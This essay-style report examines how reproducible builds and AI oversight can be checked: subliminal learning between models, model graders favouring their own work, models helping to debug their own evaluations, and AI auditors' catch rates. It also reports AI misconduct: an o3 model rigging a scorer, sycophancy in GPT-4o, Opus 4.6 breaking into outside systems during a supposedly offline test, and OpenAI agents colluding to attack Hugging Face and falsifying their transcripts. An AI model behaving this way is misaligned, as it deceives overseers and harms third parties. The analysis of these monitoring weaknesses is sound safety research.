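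Harmless differences often prevent two compilations of the same source code from producing identical files. Levsen (2026), in *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, lists the time of compilation and the name of the folder where it took place as common causes. If a program records its compilation time, compiling it at 10:41 and again at 10:42 will produce different files.

In May 2026, Debian, a widely used version of Linux, announced in *bits from the release team* that it would block new packages that nobody could reproduce and existing ones that had stopped being reproducible. heise online's *Debian 14* explains that the rule applies to packages entering the testing area for the next version. Levsen reported at the time that independent rebuilds of that version matched 97.2% of its packages for ordinary PC processors. Debian still allows exceptions, and it does not yet remove older packages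 that have never been reproducible.

Other software is further behind. In August 2026, Cannon wrote in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that Python's package system still had no defined way to do reproducible builds. The July 2026 report from Reproducible Builds, a project that promotes the practice, summarises a study of 12,180 popular Python releases. Two automatic rebuilding tools produced identical files only 15% and 19% of the time. The researchers' own program, which ignores differences it considers harmless, accepted 60% and 79% of the rebuilds whose source code matched. This makes checking easier, but it requires a judgment about which differences are harmless, which a bit-for-bit comparison avoids. Wheeler had warned that it is extremely difficult to show that a difference is harmless when an attacker may have put it there.

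Rebuilding a program can expose tampering on one company's computer, but it can miss a fault in a shared compiler. Ten people who rebuild a program with the same corrupted compiler will get ten identical corrupted copies. Their agreement would be no better evidence than that of the laboratories that confirmed N-rays because they all expected the same lines. To catch the kind of fault Thompson described, at least one of them has to use tools with a different origin.

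### From compilers to language models

AI developers have a similar problem when they use one model to write training data for the next, or to check its work. Diverse double-compiling is much harder to apply to models, because a compiler is deterministic and has source code that determines what its executable should be. A language model normally picks each word partly at random. Developers can turn the randomness off, but no source text determines the right answer to every request, so a consistent answer can still be wrong.

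A company could loosely imitate Wheeler's procedure if it used one model to write training data for a second and now worries that the second has picked up a quirk from the first. It could ask an unrelated model to write similar data and train a fresh copy of the second model on it. It would then have to compare the two trained models' behaviour, because their internal settings would certainly differ.

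If the suspect model named the cat as its favourite animal in 15 of 100 answers and the new one did so in 12, the difference could easily be due to chance. With 1,500 and 1,200 out of 10,000 answers, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, but the unrelated model might have passed on a quirk of its own, such as a dislike of cats. The company would also have to think of asking about animals, because a test of behaviour covers only the questions asked. A bit-for-bit comparison covers everything in a compiler, including faults that nobody has imagined.

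### A preference hidden in numbers

The company's worry is realistic. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and repeats much of it. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers and separators, then train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes chooses the cat much more often than it did before training.

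Cloud's team found the effect when teacher and student came from the same starting model, but not when their starting models had different random settings. Their mathematical explanation was that if the two start with the same settings, then under certain conditions, training the student to imitate the teacher's output moves the student's settings in a direction similar to the change that gave the teacher its bias. A student that starts with different settings may learn to produce the same numbers through some other change that doesn't affect its preference among animals.

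A person reading the lists will find no mention of cats, just as a person reading the source of Thompson's compiler will find no extra password. The resemblance is only partial, because nobody has to plant the trait deliberately and the lists do contain the signal, although a reader can't recognise it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that in some small models much of the signal lay in how often each number appeared. New lists generated at random with the same frequencies preserved 40% to 92% of the effect. In another family of models, such lists preserved only 5% to 36%, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the request probably mattered more there.

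Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In one of Nief's experiments, the share of a student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from about 9% to 50%, but it was only about 13% when the researchers left out the standard opening instruction that the student had seen during training. Nief and his colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the student's settings instead of training only a small add-on, which is a common way to save computing power. They concluded that the effect was a fragile by-product of the add-on method. Tang's team did get the effect while training all the settings, though in a much smaller model.

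Tang and colleagues also found that the effect can occur when teacher and student don't share a starting model, but that sharing one usually makes it far stronger. They compared students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student came from the same model in the Pythia family, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control did. Among those students, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting settings and had read their original training text in a different order, 19% of students showed a stronger preference than every control, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

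The advantage of a shared start was much less clear when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Developers often train small models this way because the probabilities carry more information than finished text. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. The text never mentioned bears, but the teacher gave bear-related words a higher probability than usual, and the student could learn from that. When the researchers removed animal names from the calculation, much less of the preference passed to the student.

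It is therefore harder to show that two models have different origins than to show this for two compilers. Two models from rival companies may have been trained on much of the same public text, and one may have been trained on the other's output. They are still probably a better pair for checking each other than two versions of one model. These experiments tested training, so they do not show whether model graders miss faults in models from the same family.

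Researchers can also look for a hidden trait in the student's settings instead of the training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes identifying an acquired trait by comparing the trained student with the starting model. This is closer to comparing executables than to reading source code. But it can reveal only what training changed, so it would miss a fault already in the starting model.

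## AI developers' impressions of their own models, 2022 to 2026

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

People who talk to a language model every day ask it about far more things than tests cover, and they sometimes notice what the tests missed. They can also come to believe things that their conversations do not support.

In autumn 2021 Google asked software engineer Blake Lemoine to check whether its model LaMDA produced hateful or discriminatory language. Long conversations suited this task, because anyone can read a hateful sentence and agree that it is there. But Lemoine also talked to LaMDA about religion, rights and death, and concluded that it was sentient, meaning it had feelings and experiences. He put the case to Google executives in April 2022. That June Google placed him on paid leave, and he told his story to the Washington Post and published an edited transcript.

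In the transcript, Lemoine asked whether LaMDA would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and its reply was yes. A program trained to continue conversations plausibly would probably produce that reply whether or not it felt anything. Another reply described enjoying time with friends and family, which LaMDA did not have. Because its output was wrong about something people could check, its descriptions of feelings deserved little weight as evidence.

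When Nitasha Tiku, the Post's reporter, asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine told her this was because she had never treated it like one. He may have been right, but that would mean LaMDA's answers depended on what the questioner seemed to expect, including the answers in his own transcript. He could have tested this by interviewing LaMDA just as warmly on the assumption that it was not sentient, to see whether it agreed with that too.

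Google said its ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's claims and found no evidence for them and a lot against them. It dismissed him in July for breaking its confidentiality rules. The company was judging its own product, and the public saw only a brief summary of the review. There is also no accepted test for sentience. Even so, Lemoine's evidence was poor.

### The update that pleased everyone

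Three years later, some of OpenAI's testers had a vaguer impression of a model and turned out to be right. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It could also encourage their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

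OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, a set of reward signals scores the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that score highly. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made other changes that had each looked beneficial separately. OpenAI thinks that together these changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

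The new version generally did well in automated tests before release, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Experienced OpenAI staff also talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and it decided to rely on the favourable results from the automated tests and the A/B test.

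By Sunday 27 April the company could see this was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured users' approval, which had also helped to train the update. Someone who enjoys being flattered is likely to press thumbs-up in both cases, so a larger test of the same kind might have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. The expert testers compared the model with a written description of how it should behave, which discourages sycophancy. Unlike the employees who tried Google Buzz, they were also well placed to notice the problem, because it appeared in ordinary conversation.

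The doubts that OpenAI didn't act on were harder to judge before the release than afterwards. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that odd models are common during development and that testers can talk themselves into believing a model is good or bad. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would flag eight faulty ones and 18 sound ones, so a flagged update would have a 31% chance of being faulty (8/26). That would justify delaying a release for a few days to investigate, but not abandoning it. To find the real percentages, a company would have to record its testers' doubts before each release, including those that turned out to be unfounded.

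OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems, even when quantitative results were good. It also planned to let some outside volunteers try certain updates earlier.

### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

Developers who use AI to write code also form an impression of how much time it saves them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, checked that impression in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The 16 programmers who took part had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes.

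The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, with equal odds, so that nobody could save the easy tasks for AI. The 246 tasks averaged two hours each. The programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and could choose not to use AI even when it was allowed.

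The programmers in the study expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut that time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts in economics had predicted that AI would save 39% of the time, and those in machine learning had predicted 38%.

The programmers reported their own working times, so they were the source of both the figures showing the slowdown and the belief in a speed-up. Recording how long a task took is fairly easy, but estimating how long it would have taken without AI is much harder, because anyone who repeats a task has already learned from the first attempt. A self-experimenter who compares today's headache with a remembered average has the same difficulty.

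The trial had several weaknesses. It included only 16 programmers, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before, so some may still have been learning. The programmers also knew when they were using AI, but they expected it to help, so any bias from this would probably have hidden a slowdown.

The result was also easy to overgeneralise. An expert who knows a million-line codebase well has less to gain from an assistant than a newcomer does, and Becker and colleagues warned that many likely causes of the slowdown were specific to their setting. METR (2025) worried that readers would conclude that AI tools were useless in general, even though its own recent tests had shown AI completing tasks that take people one or two hours.

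### Programmers who would not work without AI

The 2025 figure is now out of date. METR began a second trial that August with newer tools, including coding agents. It recruited 57 programmers, ten of them from the original study, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the returning programmers' time by 18% (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and the new recruits' time by 4% (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

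Both results are consistent with no time savings, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than measured. Some people refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had withheld certain tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI would cut four of them to two hours each and make no difference to the other six, so it would save 32 hours out of 100. If she withholds those four tasks from the trial because she doesn't want to do them by hand, the trial will show no saving. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made people choosier too. Some participants also had trouble recording their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.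 METR concluded that its new data were only very weak evidence of how large the speed-up was, and began redesigning the study.

METR also tried cheaper methods. In one (METR, 2026), a model read 5,305 transcripts from seven METR technical staff and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. Compared with the time the staff actually spent, the estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. But the staff had chosen which tasks to give an AI agent, and nobody did the tasks without AI to check the model's estimates.

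In early 2026 METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and tried to separate speed from value. For example, a researcher who uses AI to build an attractive display of her data in an hour instead of two days has worked much faster, but her work is not much more valuable if the display hardly matters to her project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the medians for three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. A finding from Anthropic, which surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, illustrates the difference: 8.6% of tasks done with its coding agent were minor improvements that people would typically have put off.

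METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have given it too much weight. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

### Sixteen employees and a safety threshold

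How much a model helps its makers also matters for safety, because a model that can do research on its successors may speed up development until people can no longer assess the risks in time. Anthropic's safety policy therefore set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have to make a written case that it had identified and controlled the main dangers of the model pursuing its own goals.

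At first, automated tests helped show that models were below the threshold. By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was doing well enough on them that Anthropic also relied on a survey of 18 employees, chosen from the heaviest users of its coding agent. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6, which followed in February 2026, passed most of the tests. In one, using an experimental set-up, it made a piece of code run 427 times as fast. The researchers estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300 times. This time Anthropic based its ruling on whether the model had reached the threshold primarily on another survey.

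Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether three months of work on the surrounding software and tools would probably be enough to make Opus 4.6 a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher. This time the company deliberately included people from general research and maintenance roles, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

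Several of those last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this; some doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. In its summary, the company writes that none of the 16 believed the model could be made into a replacement.

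The company had a good reason to question contradictory answers, and it published the original split. But it describes no similar conversation with the 11 people who said no. Some of them may also have misunderstood the threshold, and perhaps one would have become less pessimistic on reflection. It would have been fairer for someone who did not know the original answers to interview all 16. The employees also knew that their employer was asking, and that a yes could mean more work before a release.

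A unanimous answer from 16 people does not rule out disagreement among the rest of the staff. If 17% of the staff thought that the model qualified, a random group of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.83¹⁶). Anthropic had better evidence in its records of real work, where it found that the model had failed many tasks that an entry-level researcher would have considered straightforward. Because the threshold required full automation, a few clear failures of this kind were stronger evidence than the 16 answers. Anthropic also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold, so the ruling mattered less than it might seem.

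### Four times as productive

Anthropic's next ruling depended even more on impressions. The company judged Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model it announced that spring, against a higher threshold, the ability to replace all of Anthropic's researchers or roughly double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic again surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of improvements to its tools. The company suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, but this time it held no such discussions.

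The main reason for its ruling was that staff had used the model extensively and the model did not seem close to replacing them. One official made this judgement based on observing the work and talking to employees. To make the judgement easier to assess, the system card includes examples of the model's failures. In one, Mythos Preview finished making a program faster, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating the same code in the hope of a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the typical result was about 7.58.

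Mythos Preview also improved on earlier models by more than Anthropic expected. On a combined index of test scores, progress became 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast, depending on where the company divided the earlier period from the later one. In interviews with Anthropic, the people responsible for the main advances attributed them to human research. But METR's trial had shown how badly people can judge AI's contribution to their own work, and the details of the advances were too sensitive to publish, though external reviewers received more of them.

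In answer to a separate question, staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argued that this was still well short of doubling the pace of progress, which would need a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected that nobody outside the company knew what staff had been asked. If "four times" meant that AI was as useful as having every employee think, write and attend meetings at four times normal speed, the change would be enormous.

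To estimate the size of the effect, Redwood assumed that research progress grows with labour to the power of 0.55, because researchers also need computers for experiments. Fourfold labour would then give about 2.15 times the research progress (4^0.55). Redwood attributed two-thirds of overall AI progress to research and the rest to larger computers, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. By the same calculation, doubling the pace of overall progress would take only 5.3 times as much labour, far below Anthropic's figure of around 40. Redwood considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, which would put the overall speedup from fourfold labour between about 1.3 and 2.1.

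Redwood guessed that AI made the staff only about 1.55 times as fast in this sense. It wanted Anthropic to publish the survey's wording and, preferably, to have outsiders question employees who understood exactly what they were estimating. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers instead of relying on workers' assessments of themselves.

Anthropic had already found that some of its staff's impressions were too favourable. In the first weeks of internal use, people credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions of its own. The company investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic noted that it had mainly followed up claims of success, so it could have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

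Outsiders, including METR and the research group Epoch AI, also tested the model. On an unpublished research problem, an early version found four of the five main insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. The researchers who set the problem considered this a significant improvement, but noticed that the model was overconfident and did not test its ideas enough. They already knew the solution, so they could see exactly what the model had missed. Anthropic's system card for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also cites METR's tests to support the company's assessment.

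### Who is doing the research?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests of a model's abilities cannot show how much the model speeds up its makers' work. That evidence has to come from inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed measuring how much of the research AI performs. Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the figure with "leads" in quotation marks.

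The estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which might overstate Claude's role. But a constant bias would not explain the increase, because a rater that wrongly credited Claude with one human-led project in ten would have reported about 10% in February too. If Anthropic used the same method for both months, a more likely error involves projects where a person has the idea and Claude does most of the work. There were probably many more of these by August, and a rater might easily credit them to Claude, as staff had done with Mythos Preview.

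Even if correct, the 26% figure would not show how much faster the research was going. If nobody would otherwise have done Claude's projects, and they were as valuable as the others, the company would be doing 35% more research (100/74). If they were mostly small improvements that nobody would otherwise have made, the gain would be much smaller. However, the figure does not count the time Claude saves on projects led by people. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

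Another approach is to measure how quickly a company's models improve, whether people or AI do the research. Anthropic argued in its system card for Mythos Preview that if this rate has not increased, a company can be reasonably sure that AI isn't speeding up its progress. But Anthropic also expects research effort to bring smaller returns over time. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a company may already need AI's help to keep its models improving at a steady rate.

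Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. The evaluators could read a sample of the projects credited to Claude and ask who had the idea for each one.

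## Models that grade and investigate themselves, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research depended on ratings by the company's own models. Developers began to rely on model graders around 2023, because a model can score thousands of answers overnight. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 and human judges to choose between pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with the people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the people agreed with one another. But it picked its own answers about 10% more often than the human judges did, and an early Claude model picked its own about 25% more often. The researchers had too little data to tell whether this was bias.

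### Preferring their own work

A model that prefers its own answer may have written the better one. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues studied what causes this preference, using summaries of news articles. They asked models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, to compare their own summaries with those by people and other models, and to identify which ones they had written. The models could often recognise their own summaries, and training models to do this better increased their self-preference roughly in proportion. Self-preference therefore seemed to depend partly on recognition, at least in these models, which are now several generations old.

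Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how models judge their own answers to mathematical, factual and programming questions, where they could check which answer was right. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but mostly because those answers were correct. When a strong model had answered wrongly, it still tended to prefer its own answer. Letting it reason at length before judging reduced this tendency.

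In its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported a test of whether Claude models score the same work differently when told that Claude produced it. A small model generated transcripts of an agent at work, some of which included unacceptable actions, such as misleading the user. Researchers asked larger Claude models to score how safely the agent had behaved, from 0 to 10, after telling them that either Claude or another AI had produced the transcript. They also varied whether the grader knew that it was itself Claude, and whether it could reason before scoring.

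Opus 4.8 showed no measurable preference in any of the four versions. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, gave slightly higher scores to transcripts labelled as Claude's, by at most 0.4 points on average. Anthropic had also reported a small bias for Claude Mythos Preview. An average difference of 0.4 would be harmless if the grader added 0.4 to every score. But the average would be the same if the grader gave one transcript in 25 a perfect 10 instead of a 0, which could hide the worst cases in an audit.

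The test was well controlled because only the label on the transcripts changed. It shows whether the name "Claude" sways the grader. Anthropic used a different model's transcripts to keep graders from recognising their own work, so the result cannot rule out the kind of preference Panickssery found. A grader could also overlook a bad action because it would have done the same thing itself, whatever name is on the transcript.

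Self-preference still affects judgments of real work. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch had graded the models' work by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, so its graders may also have somewhat favored their own way of doing things. Even so, a researcher who asks a model to choose between its own draft and a colleague's should probably not rely on the answer.

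### Opus 4.6 debugs its own tests

A model can influence a result much earlier if it helps to build the test. In the Opus 4.6 system card's discussion of "evaluation integrity under time pressure", Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation software, analyse the results and fix problems. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the tools meant to measure it. It also warned that hurried teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

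Anthropic thought the risk was small for Opus 4.6 because it considered models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this model.

The second reason is partly circular, because the model helped repair some of the tests that could have produced the missing evidence. Suppose one model in 100 trained this way has dangerous goals, and sound tests would expose 90% of such models. A clean result then lowers the chance that a model has dangerous goals from 1% to about 0.1%. If a dangerous model could avoid detection half of the time by interfering with the tests, the chance after a clean result would be about 0.55%. If it could always avoid detection, the chance would stay at 1%.

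In the worst case, then, the argument depends entirely on the first reason. Anthropic has learned what its training usually produces mainly by evaluating earlier models, and it has increasingly used Claude for those evaluations too. The argument is not completely circular, because earlier models were less capable of subtle interference and Anthropic also uses outside testers. A model would need considerable skill to alter several kinds of test over many weeks without anyone noticing an odd change.

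"No evidence" can also mean that nobody has looked in the right place. In January 2026, a month before the release, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' computer systems during a cybersecurity evaluation that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic discovered this serious incident only in August, although a record of it had existed for months. Anthropic did not find that the model had goals beyond its assigned task, so the discovery does not contradict the February statement.

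A well-meaning model could still bias the results. Suppose a safety test wrongly flags ten runs and wrongly passes ten others. The flagged runs worry staff, who ask the model to investigate them. The model correctly shows that ten of the flags were mistakes, and staff remove those flags. Nobody investigates the runs that passed, so the final count of unsafe runs is ten too low, even though every correction was right. A person could make the same mistake, but a model can investigate unwelcome results much faster.

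OpenAI described a similar practice in February 2026. It called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself" and explained that staff had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its release and diagnose test results. OpenAI presented this as an achievement, and its engineers had good reason to be pleased that the work went faster, but Anthropic discussed the same kind of help as a possible threat to its results.

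By May, Anthropic was using Claude models at several stages of the Opus 4.8 assessment. Opus 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand transcripts from the new model's training and rated how concerning they were, and several researchers read the summaries. This review showed that a model can find faults in another model from the same family. It found that in roughly one training episode in 1,000, Opus 4.8 tried to guess what a grader would reward, even where that differed from the task's intended goal.

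Anthropic also had Mythos Preview check 780 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities for signs that Opus 4.8 was deliberately underperforming. A researcher read the five transcripts that scored above a low threshold, and none showed a clear attempt to hide an ability. This procedure can reveal the grader's false alarms but not what it missed, because the researcher didn't read transcripts below the threshold. Reading a random sample of 60 of those would have helped. If the grader had missed something in 5% of the transcripts below the threshold, the sample would have included at least one such transcript about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

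Mythos Preview reviewed the draft report on Opus 4.8's alignment, with access to many internal staff discussions. It judged the draft broadly accurate but pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested whether the model was gaming its training. Anthropic agreed and published the criticism. While preparing the review, staff had noticed that Mythos Preview would find its earlier favourable review of Opus 4.7 and produce a very similar one, so they told it not to look for it.

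### When two graders miss the same problems

A second grader helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. Suppose two graders each miss 20% of problems. They both miss the same 4% of problems (0.2 × 0.2) if their misses are independent, and the same 20% if their misses always coincide. For a correlation *r* between 0 (independent misses) and 1 (identical misses), the share that both miss is 0.2² + *r* × 0.2 × 0.8. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.04 + 0.08, or 12%.

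| Correlation between misses | Share both graders miss | Out of 1,000 problems, both miss | Of the first grader's 200 misses, the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 40 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 120 | 80 |
| 1 | 20% | 200 | 0 |

A less accurate grader can therefore be more useful as a second check if its errors are more independent of the first grader's. If the first grader misses 20% of problems, adding a second that independently misses 40% leaves 8% missed by both (0.2 × 0.4). Adding one that misses only 20%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first grader's, leaves 12%. Diverse double-compiling relies on the same principle.

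Researchers can estimate the correlation between two graders' misses by planting faults. If they plant 200 and each grader misses 40, independent graders would miss about eight of the same faults. If the graders miss 24 of the same faults, the correlation is about 0.5. But the correlation may be much higher for faults subtler than the planted ones.

Graders from different companies are not fully independent either. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, wrong answers picked at random would match about 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) found that model judges gave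 higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Using a grader from another company probably helps, but less than people might expect.

Human checkers differ more from a model than other models do. In a test of its pre-release audit, Anthropic used three models designed to commit sabotage. Its automated auditor exposed only one of them. A human auditor provided the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the automated system had rated most concerning. The system could rate a transcript as suspicious without working out what was wrong with it, and the person could then identify the problem. But the person relied on those ratings to choose what to read, and might never have seen the saboteurs' transcripts if the system had given them low scores.

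### What AI auditors catch

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), Andy Hall and Dan Thompson tested how well models can find misbehaviour in other agents' transcripts. They used METR's collection of transcripts from leading models working on its benchmark tasks. Human reviewers had labelled some of these for misbehaviour, so the auditing models' findings could be checked against the labels. Hall and Thompson reran METR's earlier tests with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and added the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also used a second set of transcripts, from agents that had taken risks while working for real users.

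The tests focused on two kinds of misbehaviour. In reward hacking, an agent cheats to get a good score, and in sandbagging, it hides what it can do. An auditor can catch more of both by flagging more transcripts, so a fair comparison has to fix the rate of false alarms. When the strongest auditors wrongly flagged 5% of harmless transcripts, they caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

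Some of these cases were easier than a real investigation would be. For example, OpenAI's o3 model had altered a scoring program so that it always gave a passing grade, and wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would now accept every submission as correct. Every auditor caught this. The sandbagging cases were more artificial. Researchers had typically told a model to do badly and then edited the instruction out of its reasoning, so its behavior may not look much like that of a model that does badly for reasons of its own. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to act as auditors.

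A false-alarm rate of 5% is a serious problem when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a company audits 100,000 transcripts, and one in 1,000 contains sandbagging. The auditor catches 80 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flags 4,995 of the other 99,900 transcripts. Only 1.6% of its alarms are real. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, finding those 80 cases takes about 850 hours. If one transcript in ten contained sandbagging, 64% of the alarms would be real.

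Requiring two auditors to agree would reduce the false alarms, but how much depends on how correlated their errors are. If the errors are independent, two such auditors will both flag about 250 harmless transcripts and 64 real cases. If the correlation is 0.5, they will both flag about 2,600 harmless transcripts and 72 real cases.

Hall and Thompson concluded that the auditors they tried are not good enough where someone must catch almost every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second conclusion holds if misbehaviour is fairly common. A company that knows its auditor's error rates can correct for them. If an auditor catches 80% of bad transcripts, wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and flags 12.5% overall, the true share of bad transcripts is (12.5 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 10%. But if only one transcript in 1,000 is bad, the same auditor will flag 5.075% of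 all transcripts, compared with 5% if none are bad. To tell the difference, a company would have to know the false-alarm rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

Auditors have improved quickly on some tasks. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured what share of the errors models could find in economics papers that evaluate government policies. The best models found about 30% early in 2025 and about five in six by February 2026. In July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in the part of the test with one error per paper. That figure does not include false alarms, which the researchers measured with an older model. A paper is also a fairly short, finished argument, whereas an agent's transcript can run to millions of words, many of which may be irrelevant.

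Hall and Thompson had only begun to study whether an auditor is lenient towards models from its own company, and investigators at OpenAI had already had to work without knowing the answer.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation began communicating with each other during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

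OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. They worked at the company for six days over three visits. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Most of the transcripts were extremely long.

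The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models under investigation. These agents often managed large teams of other agents. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in computing credits and repeatedly raised the limit on how fast the investigators could use them. METR took no other payment. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. An internal research model accounted for nearly all the rest, and the investigators could not question it.

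GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore both a subject and the main instrument. The three investigators still made the judgments, but most of the material they judged had already been processed by the model. Its agents produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, which were often hard to follow and did not always highlight what mattered. The investigators checked as much as they could by hand, but isolated messages made little sense without much context. METR writes that in practice the investigators had to defer to the agents to a substantial extent.

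They found several errors. One agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The records were also unreliable, because some of the agents under investigation had falsified command results in their own transcripts. A search with GPT-5.6 Sol found 96 such transcripts, about 7%, but missed several others, including one from the agent that had started the main message board. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, but more convincing ones would have been harder to find.

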